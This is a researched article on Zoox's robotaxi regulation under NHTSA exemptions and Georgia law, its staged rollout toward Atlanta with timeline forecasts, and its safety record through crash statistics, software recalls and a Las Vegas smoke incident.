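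Morrison has publicly answered worries about robotaxis by saying that NHTSA reacts quickly. He acknowledged that the vehicles sometimes stop in the middle of the road or struggle to leave a car park, and that some have passed school buses or got in the way of emergency crews. The agency responded to the more serious incidents with investigations and recalls, he said, and it can withdraw Zoox's exemption if it sees major safety problems. This is a reasonable account of what happens after something goes wrong, and Zoox's recent software recall over driving in heavy smoke is an example. But it does not provide the evidence Kurdock wanted before the vehicles went into service.

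### Permission that can change

A robotaxi company changes its software often and wants to drive on new streets, at higher speeds and in worse weather as the software improves. A fixed two-year exemption suits this badly because Zoox would soon want to go beyond any strict limits NHTSA set, while loose limits would mean the agency was approving driving that nobody had yet tested.

NHTSA therefore split the permission in two. The exemption waives the eight standards and sets the number of vehicles, and a separate Operational Authorization sets the conditions under which they may run. Baker Donelson explains that a company can start manufacturing and operating straight away under an initial authorization, then ask NHTSA to change it later. For instance, a request to drive on faster roads could lead to a revised authorization without changing the exemption. NHTSA can also tighten the conditions,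 suspend the authorization or revoke it.

Many of the conditions Baker Donelson describes resemble those of 2025. Zoox must still have trained remote assistants available at all times, and it may not operate in bad weather. It must also file monthly reports and send data and video to NHTSA after a crash. The rule on young children seems slightly looser. The firm says it bars unaccompanied children under eight, whereas the earlier letter barred all children under eight.

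The conditions also require Zoox to tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and to be able to order the whole fleet to stop if someone identifies an imminent danger. All remote operators must be in the United States. Zoox's already are, so it should meet this condition easily, but Waymo would have to replace its staff abroad.

NHTSA also plans to use data from the reports in writing the national standard. Zoox can run a business before the rules for automated driving exist, and in return it helps the agency work out what they should be.

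The arrangement limits the public's say in the operating terms. People had 30 days in March and April 2026 to comment on the exemption, but could not yet know which cities or speeds NHTSA would later allow. The agency said then that it might change the terms through letters, which it would publish, but it did not promise to ask for comments first. A Home Park resident who objected to a higher speed limit for robotaxis might learn of it only after NHTSA had agreed to it.

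### Which permission covers Atlanta?

The demonstration letter cannot have authorized the Atlanta rides, because it did not list the city and had expired three months before they began. Zoox is most likely running them under the commercial exemption, together with an Operational Authorization that includes Atlanta or is broad enough to cover it.

No federal document that names Atlanta appears to be public, so outsiders cannot confirm which permission Zoox is using there or whether it allows fares. The commercial exemption allows paid rides in principle, but an authorization could still restrict them in a particular city.

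The gap could have several innocent explanations. The initial authorization may set general conditions without naming cities, or NHTSA may not yet have posted a newer authorization. Zoox could also have obtained a second demonstration exemption for places where it is not ready to charge for rides.

Zoox probably has some form of permission. It announced the launch publicly, and NHTSA could respond to a violation by withdrawing the exemption that Zoox's paid service in Las Vegas depends on. Zoox did once run its vehicles for two years on a reading of the law that NHTSA disputed, but it had much less to lose then.

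The free rides in Atlanta don't show which exemption Zoox has, since it could offer them under either kind. Fares would be better evidence, because a demonstration exemption on the 2025 terms would forbid them. Carrier Management also mentions published maps in connection with the new exemption, so a map that included Home Park and Atlantic Station would be the simplest confirmation. Early riders could also check the cabin for a label identifying the car as a demonstration vehicle. The 2025 letter required one, so finding it in Atlanta would suggest a demonstration exemption, unless Zoox had just not removed it.

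### Georgia asks for little more

Georgia has allowed cars to drive with nobody inside since 1 July 2017. It was the third state to do so, according to the Eno Center for Transportation (2017), a transport research organisation. Eno criticised the law for leaving unclear which levels of automation it covered. This matters much less for Zoox, because nobody in the cabin can drive its vehicle, than it might for a car that can drive itself on motorways but needs a person elsewhere.

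Under the main section, the Georgia Code's *Operational Rules for Autonomous Vehicles; State Consumer Laws Applicable* (2022), a company can run a fully autonomous vehicle with no human driver aboard if the vehicle meets five conditions:

- It can follow Georgia's traffic and equipment laws and its manufacturer has certified that it meets the federal safety standards, unless it has an exemption.
- It can do what the law requires after a crash.
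- It can bring itself to a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, if the automated driving system fails.
- It has liability insurance up to at least the limits that the code sets elsewhere. Until the end of 2019 the minimum was two and a half times as high.
- Its registration identifies it as fully autonomous, or it has a lawful registration from outside Georgia.

The first condition ties Georgia's permission to NHTSA's. Zoox no longer claims that its vehicle meets all the federal standards, so it relies on the exception for exempt vehicles. If NHTSA revoked the exemption, the robotaxi would also lose its permission to operate in Georgia, without any action by the state.

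The Georgia Code's *Accidents Involving Operation of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) also adapts the duties that a human driver has at a crash scene but an empty car cannot carry out. The vehicle must stay where it is, and either the vehicle or its operator must promptly contact the local police and give them the information the law requires. For a Zoox with nobody aboard, the remote staff would probably make that call.

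Some of Georgia's vehicle equipment rules assumed a driver, as the federal standards did, and in 2021 the legislature removed this obstacle too. LegiScan's *GA SB165* (2021) records that a bill to exempt fully autonomous vehicles from some of these rules passed its final votes by 51 to 0 in the Senate and 166 to 0 in the House. The *Equipment and Inspection of Motor Vehicles* chapter now says that equipment rules meant to help a human driver do not apply to a vehicle that only an automated system can drive, unless federal law requires otherwise. This exemption covers Zoox's robotaxi but not its test vehicles, which anyone with a licence can drive.

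The code regulates the commercial use of autonomous vehicles under the same short list of provisions as any other use, "notwithstanding any other provision of law to the contrary". On a plain reading, a company that meets the five conditions can charge passengers without a separate state permit for robotaxis. State consumer protection law still applies, as a 2018 amendment made clear, so Zoox could not mislead riders about the price. Passengers are responsible for wearing their seat belts and putting children in suitable seats.

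A 2026 copy of the Georgia Code lists no later amendment to the main section, but in February 2026 a member of the Georgia House proposed a committee to study the state's laws on autonomous vehicles. Under the Georgia House of Representatives' *Creating the House Study Committee on Code Revisions for Autonomous Vehicles*, the committee would have considered safety oversight and who is at fault when such a vehicle breaks a traffic law or hits something. Legilist's *HR 1371* (2026) shows a favourable committee report on 19 March and nothing after that. The study committee would in any case have ceased to exist on 1 December 2026, so creating one now would require a new proposal.

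### What Atlanta can decide

Georgia law gives Atlanta little control over whether robotaxis operate in the city. It bars anyone from adopting rules on the operation of autonomous vehicles that limit the authority the law grants to run them. This provision doesn't mention cities, but it has no exception for them.

In August 2026 a union of rideshare drivers asked the city council for a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride, a cap on the number of vehicles, more data reporting and a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport. Some of these measures would need action by the state, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026).

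The cap looks legally weakest because limiting the number of robotaxis limits the authority to operate them. The city could argue that a fee limits nothing because it keeps no vehicle off the road, but Zoox or Waymo could reply that state law alone governs their business. The airport may be the city's best opportunity, though this is still a distant concern for Zoox. Atlanta owns the airport, and an airport's owner usually has some control over which companies can pick up passengers there.

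Atlanta can still manage its streets, for example by closing one for a festival, but making a robotaxi respect the closure may be harder. *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here*, a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), has a photograph of four Atlanta police officers surrounding a robotaxi that had tried to enter a street closed for an event. NACTO advises cities to appoint one person to handle robotaxi matters before the vehicles arrive and to learn from places that already have them, both of which a city can do without the power to refuse a company entry.

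Congress may reduce local powers further. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel voted 12 to 11 in February 2026 to advance the Self Drive Act, which would create federal rules for autonomous vehicles and limit what states and cities can regulate. Baker Donelson wrote in August that efforts in Congress seemed to have stalled. The bill would probably change less in Georgia, which already restricts local rules, than in states that require permits.

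### Nevada and California want permits

Nevada is one of those states. In June 2025 the Nevada Transportation Authority (2025) gave Zoox a temporary permit to carry passengers in Clark County, with no more than 65 vehicles and "as free rides only". From August 2025, NHTSA also barred Zoox from charging fares there, and the federal exemption of July 2026 could lift only NHTSA's ban. Zoox said at the time that it was still working with regulators to meet Nevada's and California's requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive. Nevada must have given permission soon afterward, because paid rides began there eleven days after the federal decision. The state's later permit reportedly allows up to 1,000 robotaxis, about ten times as many as Zoox had built by then.

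California has been slower. Its Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a company can deploy driverless vehicles, and its Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. Zoox still needed deployment permits from both in July 2026, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026), so the federal exemption alone did not let the company charge riders in San Francisco. The same requirements apply in Los Angeles.

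A company can therefore move faster in Georgia, but the public gets less notice of its plans. In California, people can follow decisions by two state agencies to learn when Zoox can start charging. Georgia has no equivalent permit, so the first public sign of paid rides in Atlanta may be an announcement from Zoox or a price in its app.

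## Opening a city step by step, from mapping to paid rides

Georgia law would let Zoox charge for driverless rides almost immediately, but the company chooses to move more slowly. In a new city, it maps the streets, tests its software with a safety driver, brings in the robotaxi, carries employees and their guests, admits Explorers from a waitlist, and only then opens to everyone and charges fares. Mistakes have more serious consequences as the rollout proceeds. A map error that delays a test driver by a few minutes could leave a passenger stranded in traffic once the service is public.

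Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, said in TTNews' *Zoox Plans to Expand Robotaxi Rides to Austin, Miami* (2026) that the company chooses cities by ride-hailing demand, weather, regulation and whether it expects a viable business. Atlanta does well on regulation and demand. Zoox told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the city was one of the country's largest ride-hailing markets. The weather is less favorable because Atlanta has frequent thunderstorms, according to Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, and in 2025 Zoox's robotaxis could not drive in heavy rain anywhere without a safety driver.

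### Mapping and testing with someone at the wheel

Employees have to drive the first cars by hand because the automated driving system relies on a detailed map that does not exist yet. To build the map, the cars record details such as the shape of the roads and the position of the traffic lights. This began in Atlanta in spring 2025. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Expands Robotaxi Trials to Rival Turf in Atlanta* described a small number of converted petrol cars driving downtown that May. Zoox would not say how many cars it had or exactly where they would go, and it had no date for public rides.

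An area is ready for the next step when the map matches the streets and Zoox can keep the map up to date. A mapping error may only show later, for example when a car hesitates at a junction where a lane has moved.

Next, the software drives and the safety driver watches. Zoox planned to start this in Atlanta in summer 2025. It confirmed in a statement quoted by WSB-TV that it had begun autonomous driving there since 2025, but didn't give a month. It also said it had expanded its geofence, fleet and local team. The robotaxi's first neighbourhoods are a couple of miles north of downtown, so the test cars must have moved well beyond the streets where they started.

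This step should show how often the safety driver has to take over, and why. It is a bad sign if the car cannot get through a junction it crosses every day, and Zoox needs such cases to become very rare before it removes the driver. Takeovers because someone else ran a red light are not very worrying. Georgia's five conditions for driverless vehicles do not include publishing figures on takeovers, so people in Atlanta could see only whether the test cars kept appearing on new streets.

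### The robotaxi with employees aboard

Zoox estimates the risk from simulations, closed-course tests and road data before it sends out a vehicle that nobody aboard can control, Axios reported. It then starts with a small fleet and checks the estimate against what happens. With the robotaxi, Zoox can also test what it cannot test with a converted Toyota, such as the robotaxi's own brakes and steering, and whether remote guidance and field crews can cope without a driver aboard.

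A small area keeps crews close to any vehicle that gets stuck. In Austin, Zoox began in several central neighbourhoods, according to Remix Reality's *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Operations Onto Austin Streets* (2026). Refresh Miami's *Zoox to begin testing robotaxi service in Miami and Austin* reported that the company chose a busy ride-hailing area near the water for Miami.

At this stage, a vehicle blocking a lane is an obvious failure, but a repeated need for remote guidance is harder to see. Long pauses at the same spot day after day would be a fair clue. The company might respond by removing a street from the geofence or running for fewer hours. A shrinking operating area is therefore a worse sign than a slowly growing one, though bad weather or a big event could explain a short interruption.

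An empty robotaxi can stop wherever there is room, but a passenger wants to get in at a particular door, where a delivery van may be parked. Employees are useful first passengers because they know what to report and will probably put up with a long wait. But because they are so patient, Zoox can't learn much from them about whether the public would ride again. Before it invites the public, Zoox needs pick-ups that work without staff stepping in and enough vehicles to keep waits reasonable.

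### Letting outsiders in

San Francisco is the only city where Zoox has clearly opened Explorers, its early rider program. Riders could enter an address, choose a suggested destination or drop a pin anywhere in a service area that covered most of three districts (Awan, 2025, *Zoox launches Explorers early rider program in San Francisco*). The robotaxi dropped them off near their destination, and Zoox gave them walking directions for the rest of the way if needed.

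How far riders have to walk to the car matters a lot. A robotaxi needs a safe, legal place to stop, and a human driver can be more flexible about where that is. A two-minute walk may not bother a tourist, but it could rule out the service for someone with heavy shopping or a bad knee. If Explorers in Atlanta often have to walk to the next street, Zoox still needs better pick-up points.

The waitlist lets Zoox match the number of riders to the size of its fleet. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025) reported that Zoox would admit people from the list based on their location and as it added robotaxis.

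Zoox expanded the San Francisco programme in June 2026, adding trips to eight restaurants and to landmarks such as the Ferry Building, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*. In a March press release, carried by CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone*, the company had promised to quadruple the programme's area. It said that many competitors had started in more residential areas, while Zoox was heading for the places where most ride-hailing happens. It also said that people were beginning to use the robotaxi for ordinary journeys as well as for the experience. An early rider programme should look for this change, but Zoox gave no figures for it.

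Zoox seems to have skipped the Explorers stage in Las Vegas. Its free public service there began with fixed stops, which avoid much of the difficulty of finding a kerb to stop at and probably made it easier to admit everyone at once. By March 2026 Zoox had more than doubled the number of stops, adding the convention centre and most of the big hotels on the Strip. Offering free rides to everyone also lets the company see what happens when many people want vehicles at the same time, such as after a concert.

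### Fares and the airport in Las Vegas

Zoox does not appear to have published how long its passengers wait. In March 2026 the company said it was responding to feedback by introducing more precise arrival times and showing riders an estimate before they booked. It said it was also working to shorten waits. Riders had presumably complained about at least some of this. They still gave the service an average of 4.7 stars across Las Vegas and San Francisco, by Zoox's own count, though nobody had paid for a ride at that point.

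Riders can have trouble finding the right vehicle because Zoox robotaxis look alike. A feature called Find My Zoox lets riders pick a light and sound signal for their robotaxi, which helps at a crowded hotel entrance.

Zoox began charging fares in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026, and TechSpot described them as slightly higher than those of a standard Uber or Lyft. The higher price makes the city a test of whether people want this vehicle, because passengers who pay extra must like the cabin, prefer to ride without a driver, or value the novelty. If too few people are willing to pay extra once the novelty wears off, the signs would be discounts, empty vehicles and shorter hours.

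Airport service followed on 3 September. Passengers can book rides between Harry Reid International Airport and the Strip, with separate kerbside pick-up points for the two terminals, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*. A full vehicle has room for about one piece of luggage per person, so four people with two large suitcases each would need a second vehicle.

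Zoox began serving the airport less than four weeks after it started charging fares, but it had been preparing for about a year and a half. Its test vehicles had driven there since spring 2025, and in March 2026 it said the robotaxi would soon follow. Zoox also planned to test its event service at the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena with employees before opening it to the public. It seems to repeat the same steps for each difficult place within a city, so opening to the public in Atlanta would not mean that airport rides were coming soon.

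### Six cities compared

The table gives the dates for every city where Zoox's robotaxi carries passengers, as of early December 2026.

| City | Test vehicles | Robotaxi on public roads | Explorers | Free rides for anyone | Fares | Airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Before 2023 | 2023 | Apparently skipped | September 2025 | 10 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| San Francisco | 2017 | Late 2024 | November 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
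| Austin | Mid-2024 | Late March 2026 | Promised for 2026 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Miami | Mid-2024 | By August 2026 | Promised for 2026 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Atlanta | Spring 2025 | November 2026 | Planned for 2027 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Los Angeles | Spring 2025 | November 2026 | After a waitlist opens in 2027 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

Zoox brought its robotaxi to Austin about 21 months after its first test vehicles arrived there, and took about a year and a half to do the same in Atlanta and Los Angeles. San Francisco took seven years, but for much of that time the robotaxi was not ready for public roads. This step now looks fairly routine, though Zoox doesn't always introduce the robotaxi in the order it began testing in each city. Seattle was already a test market when Zoox arrived in Atlanta, and it still has no robotaxi. Leggett (2026), in *Zoox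 takes robotaxi services to more US cities*, counted twelve locations in September, including newly added Houston and San Diego. Half of the twelve have only test vehicles.

The time between the robotaxi's first drives and its first outside riders has varied much more. It was about two years in Las Vegas and about one in San Francisco. In Austin, it has been more than eight months so far.

San Francisco's Explorers have been riding for over a year, but the service is still not open to everyone. When the programme began, Zoox hoped to end the waitlist in 2026, according to *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco*. Only Las Vegas has gone from free public rides to paid ones, which took 11 months. Zoox spent most of that time waiting for federal permission, since fares began ten days after NHTSA's exemption took effect.

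### Has Zoox kept its promise to Austin and Miami?

In March 2026, Zoox said it would welcome Explorers in both cities "later this year". FOX 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin* reported the same plan as employee rides began there. By early December, neither city appears to have opened to outsiders. The local radio station Hits 97.3 reported in *No Steering Wheel. No Brake Pedals* (2026) that the public could not yet ride in Miami on 7 August. Herger still listed both cities as testing on 13 November. In a 25 November rundown of Zoox's cities, Hall named only San Francisco as having an early rider programme.

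Outsiders may have ridden in Austin or Miami, but Zoox publicised the start of Explorers in San Francisco and would have good reason to do so again. It has until 31 December to meet its target, which it now looks more likely to miss.

The company has missed similar dates before. In 2024 it said its Explorers programme would start in early 2025, but the programme opened that November, according to Electrek. In December 2025 Zoox expected to charge fares in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, according to Gerut. Las Vegas fares began several months late. By September, Zoox had applied for one of the two California permits it needs to charge, and a spokeswoman called it "a couple-month process".

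Zoox does better at meeting its dates for getting vehicles onto the street. In October 2024 it was due to deploy robotaxis in San Francisco within weeks, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Zoox to launch robo-taxi service in San Francisco and Las Vegas* (2024), and it apparently did so roughly on time. Its robotaxi also reached Austin by the end of March 2026, as Evans had said it would. Zoox has met some dates for public rides too. In May 2025 it planned to admit the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco by the end of the year, and it did. The 2027 date for Atlanta is therefore credible, but Zoox has more often missed dates of this kind.

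### When Atlanta might open

The table below starts from 13 November 2026 and applies the pace of other cities to Atlanta. The top row assumes that Explorers takes as long to open in Atlanta as it would have taken in Austin if it opened there now. It then adds the five weeks Waymo took in Atlanta to expand from selected riders to Uber customers in general.

| Pace | First free rides for outsiders | Paid rides for anyone |
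|---|---|---|
| Austin so far, then Waymo in Atlanta | July 2027 | Late August 2027 |
| San Francisco | November 2027 | Late 2028 at the earliest |
| Las Vegas | Late 2028 | Late 2029 |

The top row is close to a best case, because Zoox has never moved that fast. The bottom row is probably too slow. Las Vegas was one of the first places where the robotaxi drove on public roads, so Zoox was learning how the vehicle behaved and learning the city at the same time. Companies tend to speed up with practice. By Hall's dates, Waymo took 13 months in Los Angeles to go from launching its service to opening it to anyone, but only five weeks in Atlanta.

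The long wait for fares in Las Vegas also had a legal cause that may no longer apply. If Zoox's federal permission allows fares in Atlanta, the company could skip the free public rides that Las Vegas had for 11 months and go straight from Explorers to a paid service, since Georgia requires no further permit. San Francisco is an imperfect guide too, because Zoox cannot charge there yet and so has less reason to let everyone in.

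Other differences could make Zoox's rollout slower in Atlanta than in Las Vegas. Zoox was able to begin on the Strip with a few stops at places nearly every visitor wants to reach, while people in Atlanta's Home Park neighborhood will want rides to and from their front doors. Atlanta is also much rainier. If Zoox has to suspend rides in every thunderstorm, the service will be unavailable just when many people would rather not walk.

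The size of the fleet may matter most. TechSpot put it at about 100 vehicles in September. An even split between six cities would give each about 17, but Las Vegas presumably has far more because it has the only paying passengers. A robotaxi in Atlanta earns nothing for now. Until the factory produces many more, sending one there means giving up fares it could collect in Las Vegas, including from people who book through Uber.

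The first free rides for outsiders in Atlanta will most likely come between September 2027 and spring 2028. Paid rides for anyone could follow between early 2028 and early 2029. These are rough ranges, based on very few cities. Zoox's current federal exemption ends on 31 July 2028, so the company would need an extension or new rules to offer paid rides after that date. FOX 10 Phoenix reported that Zoox plans paid rides in ten more cities, but Atlanta is not one of the six it named.

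Zoox's progress in Austin will give an early indication of whether it can meet its 2027 date in Atlanta. Zoox has given itself about thirteen and a half months to get from the robotaxi's debut in Atlanta to rides for Explorers. The same amount of time will have passed since the Austin debut in mid-May 2027. If people outside the company still can't ride in Austin by then, Zoox will have to move faster in Atlanta than it did in Austin to meet that date.

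## Judging whether the robotaxis are safe enough

Zoox itself decides when its robotaxi is ready to carry the public in Atlanta. Neither federal standards nor Georgia law requires a test of how well the software drives. Anyone checking that decision has to rely on crash reports, recall filings, Zoox's own safety calculations and studies of other companies' robotaxis.

By August 2026 Zoox's robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles on public roads and carried nearly 1 million riders, Axios reported. Waymo's had driven more than 220 million miles and were making about 500,000 trips a week. The gap was probably wider, because ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* gives the 220 million figure for the end of March.

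### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve an automated driving system. These reports are the only national record of such crashes, but companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drove or whether a person was supervising them. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and other companies do not, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. Zoox does give the press round mileage totals, but they combine all its cities, so they are little help in calculating a crash rate for any one city.

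The rules on what counts as a crash have changed too. Until 2025, a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash in the reports. A change in the number of reports may therefore have little to do with the driving.

The reports can also be hard to interpret. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one from San Francisco in February 2026. A Zoox test vehicle turned left and stopped abruptly, and the car behind hit it. Nobody reported an injury or called the police, though the Zoox needed a tow. The account hides the street names and does not explain why the Zoox stopped. The driver behind may have been following too closely, but a car that stops for no good reason makes such crashes more likely.

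Some people get hurt without a crash. 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes sprains, back pain, whiplash and other injuries to safety drivers in 2024 and 2025. It cites a TechCrunch count, based on federal workplace safety data, of 16 injuries at Waymo's driving contractor and up to eight at Zoox. Most happened when the car braked hard or turned sharply. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that some of these drivers needed months off work. The drivers were in converted cars, so the injury counts are weak evidence about the robotaxi itself. Still, robotaxi passengers would feel the same kind of braking, and some would be facing backwards.

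### Zoox's own calculation

In August 2026 Zoox published its safety case, an argument, supported by evidence, that its robotaxi is safe enough for the places where it drives. The main measure in the argument is how many miles Zoox expects its vehicles to drive per collision, per injury and per death. This includes harm to pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars.

Much of the estimate comes from simulation. Software searches for the conditions in which a simulated robotaxi is most likely to crash, then tests variations on them. Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets each situation on real roads. As an invented example, suppose the robotaxi hits something in one of every 1,000 simulated encounters with a van reversing out of a driveway, and it meets such a van every 10,000 miles. That situation adds one collision per 10 million miles to the estimate. In a city where it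 meets one every 2,000 miles, the same robotaxi would have one such collision every 2 million miles. An estimate for Las Vegas therefore can't be used for Atlanta.

Zoox adds the risk from hardware faults and from mistakes by its remote staff, then compares the total with human crash rates on roads with similar speeds. It also replays recordings from its fleet through new software and stages some situations on a closed course. Before clearing software for driverless use, Zoox runs it in test vehicles with a person at the wheel. Rare emergencies hardly change an average, so Zoox has a separate set of simulated emergencies in which the robotaxi has to do at least as well as a normal human driver. A second system in the vehicle, with its own perception software, checks each planned path and can intervene.

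Zoox's method is sensible, but the published version leaves out the result. The company aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) pointed out that Zoox does not define "significantly" or give its fleet's current figure. Engineers outside the company therefore cannot check whether the robotaxis meet that goal, although they can criticise the method.

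Qi Hommes, the company's safety chief, told Axios that 3 million miles of real driving gave Zoox "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That may be fair for minor collisions, but that mileage alone cannot yet justify high confidence in predictions about deaths.

### What 3 million miles can show

American roads have about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.04 deaths in 3 million miles. If Zoox's robotaxis were exactly as dangerous as ordinary drivers, they would have a 96 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death. A record without deaths so far is therefore almost no evidence of whether the robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

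To claim with 95 per cent confidence that its robotaxis have a lower death rate than human drivers, a company needs a record that a fleet with the human rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of matching. At the human rate of 0.012 deaths per million miles, the chance of driving m million miles without a death is e^(−0.012m), which falls to 5 per cent at about 250 million miles. One death would raise the required distance to nearly 400 million miles.

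*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles driving over 4 million miles a week. At the same mileage per vehicle, Zoox's current fleet of about 100 would take more than 35 years to reach 250 million miles, and a fleet of 2,500 would take less than a year and a half. These figures are rough because the national death rate includes motorways and country roads that Zoox does not use.

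Safety can be judged much sooner from more common crashes. Over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, IIHS counted 64 crashes of the kind a person would typically have reported to the police, and calculated that this was 68 per cent below the human rate. That implies a human rate of about four per million miles.

| Event | Human rate | Expected in 3 million miles | Distance without one that would show a lower rate |
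|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 0.04 | 250 million miles |
| Crash that a driver would report to the police | About 4 per million miles | 12 | 750,000 miles |

If Zoox's robotaxis had six or fewer such crashes in their 3 million miles, that would be good evidence that they crash less often than people do, but a total of nine could easily be due to luck.

Nobody can tell from the public record whether Zoox's robotaxis are safe enough. NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026, according to The Next Web. IIHS judged that 22 per cent of the crashes it examined, from all companies, were serious enough for a driver to report. If the same share applied to Zoox, it would have had about 27 such crashes in 3 million miles, or nine per million miles, which is more than twice the human rate.

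But that calculation is unfair to Zoox, because the 123 crashes include those of test vehicles, while the 3 million miles exclude the test vehicles' driving. No public total seems to cover the test vehicles' autonomous miles in every city. If the robotaxis and test vehicles had together driven about 7 million autonomous miles by March, Zoox would have matched human drivers. To match Waymo, they would have needed about 21 million. The 22 per cent is also uncertain, since it comes from reports filed up to 2024, before NHTSA reduced the number of trivial crashes that companies must report. Without Zoox's total autonomous mileage, these figures can't show whether it is safer or more dangerous than the average driver.

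### Five software recalls

Zoox has filed five software recalls since March 2025. These are formal safety recalls that it carries out by updating its vehicles' software. The filings contain much more detail about individual faults than crash reports do.

The first recall was for hard braking. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within four days. In Las Vegas, the software had braked too hard for a cyclist alongside. In San Francisco, it had wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle that was weaving between lanes. NHTSA opened an investigation that May. According to the chronology Zoox gave NHTSA, the company's preliminary view was that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the harm was small. Zoox had updated the software on all its vehicles by November 2024, but agreed to a recall only in March 2025, "in light of NHTSA's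 position". The recall covered 258 vehicles, according to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025).

In April 2025 an empty robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, without injuring anyone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault Zoox found. When a car crept out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could predict with too much confidence that the car would keep coming. Above 40 mph, the robotaxi might plan its path based on that prediction and have no time to correct the mistake. Zoox stopped all driverless driving, resumed it on slower roads two days later, and returned to the faster ones after updating the software.

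A month later, someone on an e-scooter hit a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco and fell to the ground. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox found that when the vehicle was stationary or moving at no more than about 1 mph, its software could lose track of a person lying right next to it. Zoox again stopped all driverless driving until it had installed an update.

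The fourth recall began after a robotaxi made a wide right turn in August 2025 and stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox looked for similar cases and by early December had found 62 in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near a junction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes, including sudden changes of route, clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction, and vehicles that the software wrongly labelled as double-parked. A software update in November fixed some of these causes, and another in December addressed more. Zoox reported no collisions.

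The fifth recall followed a fire in Las Vegas in June 2026. The table shows the time from the first event to the last software update Zoox listed as part of the fix.

| Recall filed | Problem | Time to fix | Vehicles | Did Zoox report stopping driverless driving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Unnecessary hard braking | 197 days | 258 | No |
| 1 May 2025 | Wrong prediction about a car leaving a driveway | 9 days | 270 | Yes |
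| 22 May 2025 | Moving off beside a person on the ground | 13 days | 270 | Yes |
| December 2025 | Crossing lane lines near junctions | 115 days | 332 | No |
| July 2026 | Failing to respond to heavy smoke | 25 days | 105 | No |

The last fault affected every robotaxi Zoox had on the road. The drop to 105 recalled vehicles does not mean the fault was less widespread, because the first four recalls also covered test vehicles.

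The number of recalls is a poor measure of safety, because a company that looks harder for faults will find more of them. Waymo has recalled vehicles too. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp closure signs.

The kinds of fault are more informative. In three of Zoox's five recalls, the software misjudged what another road user was doing or about to do. Wrongly labelling a vehicle as double-parked is a familiar mistake on busy streets, and Atlanta has many of them. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a fix has worked. The test vehicle in San Francisco stopped abruptly in February 2026, almost a year after the recall for hard braking, though it may have stopped for a different reason.

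Zoox had already mentioned its safety clearance process in filings from spring 2025 when it released some of the software involved in its last two recalls. Software can evidently pass Zoox's internal check and still have a fault serious enough for a recall.

### The fire in Las Vegas

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire. Emergency crews were dealing with the fire, but nobody had coned off the area. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. One of Zoox's remote staff guided it as it reversed out, and the crews then put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries.

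This account comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox wrote. Zoox identifies two dangers in it, a crash in poor visibility and a vehicle obstructing emergency services. An empty robotaxi puts no passengers at risk, but firefighters may be working on foot in the road, and a driver who cannot see them should not drive there.

Zoox told NHTSA about the event on 25 June and filed the recall on 8 July. The software fix was not ready, so the company strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from fires. It released the fix to the whole fleet on 15 July. Zoox said the software could already detect smoke to some extent and that the fix improved this ability.

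The robotaxi had no obvious signal to stop, partly because the cones were missing. That is only a partial excuse, since most people would slow down for thick smoke even without cones. Zoox left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank, so an outsider cannot tell whether the sensors failed to detect the smoke or detected it but the software did not treat it as a reason to stop. A sensor failure would also be a problem in fog or heavy rain.

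Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind, so the rate is one in roughly 3 million miles. At that rate, without the fix, a fleet of 2,500 robotaxis, each driving as much as a Waymo, would have one about once a week.

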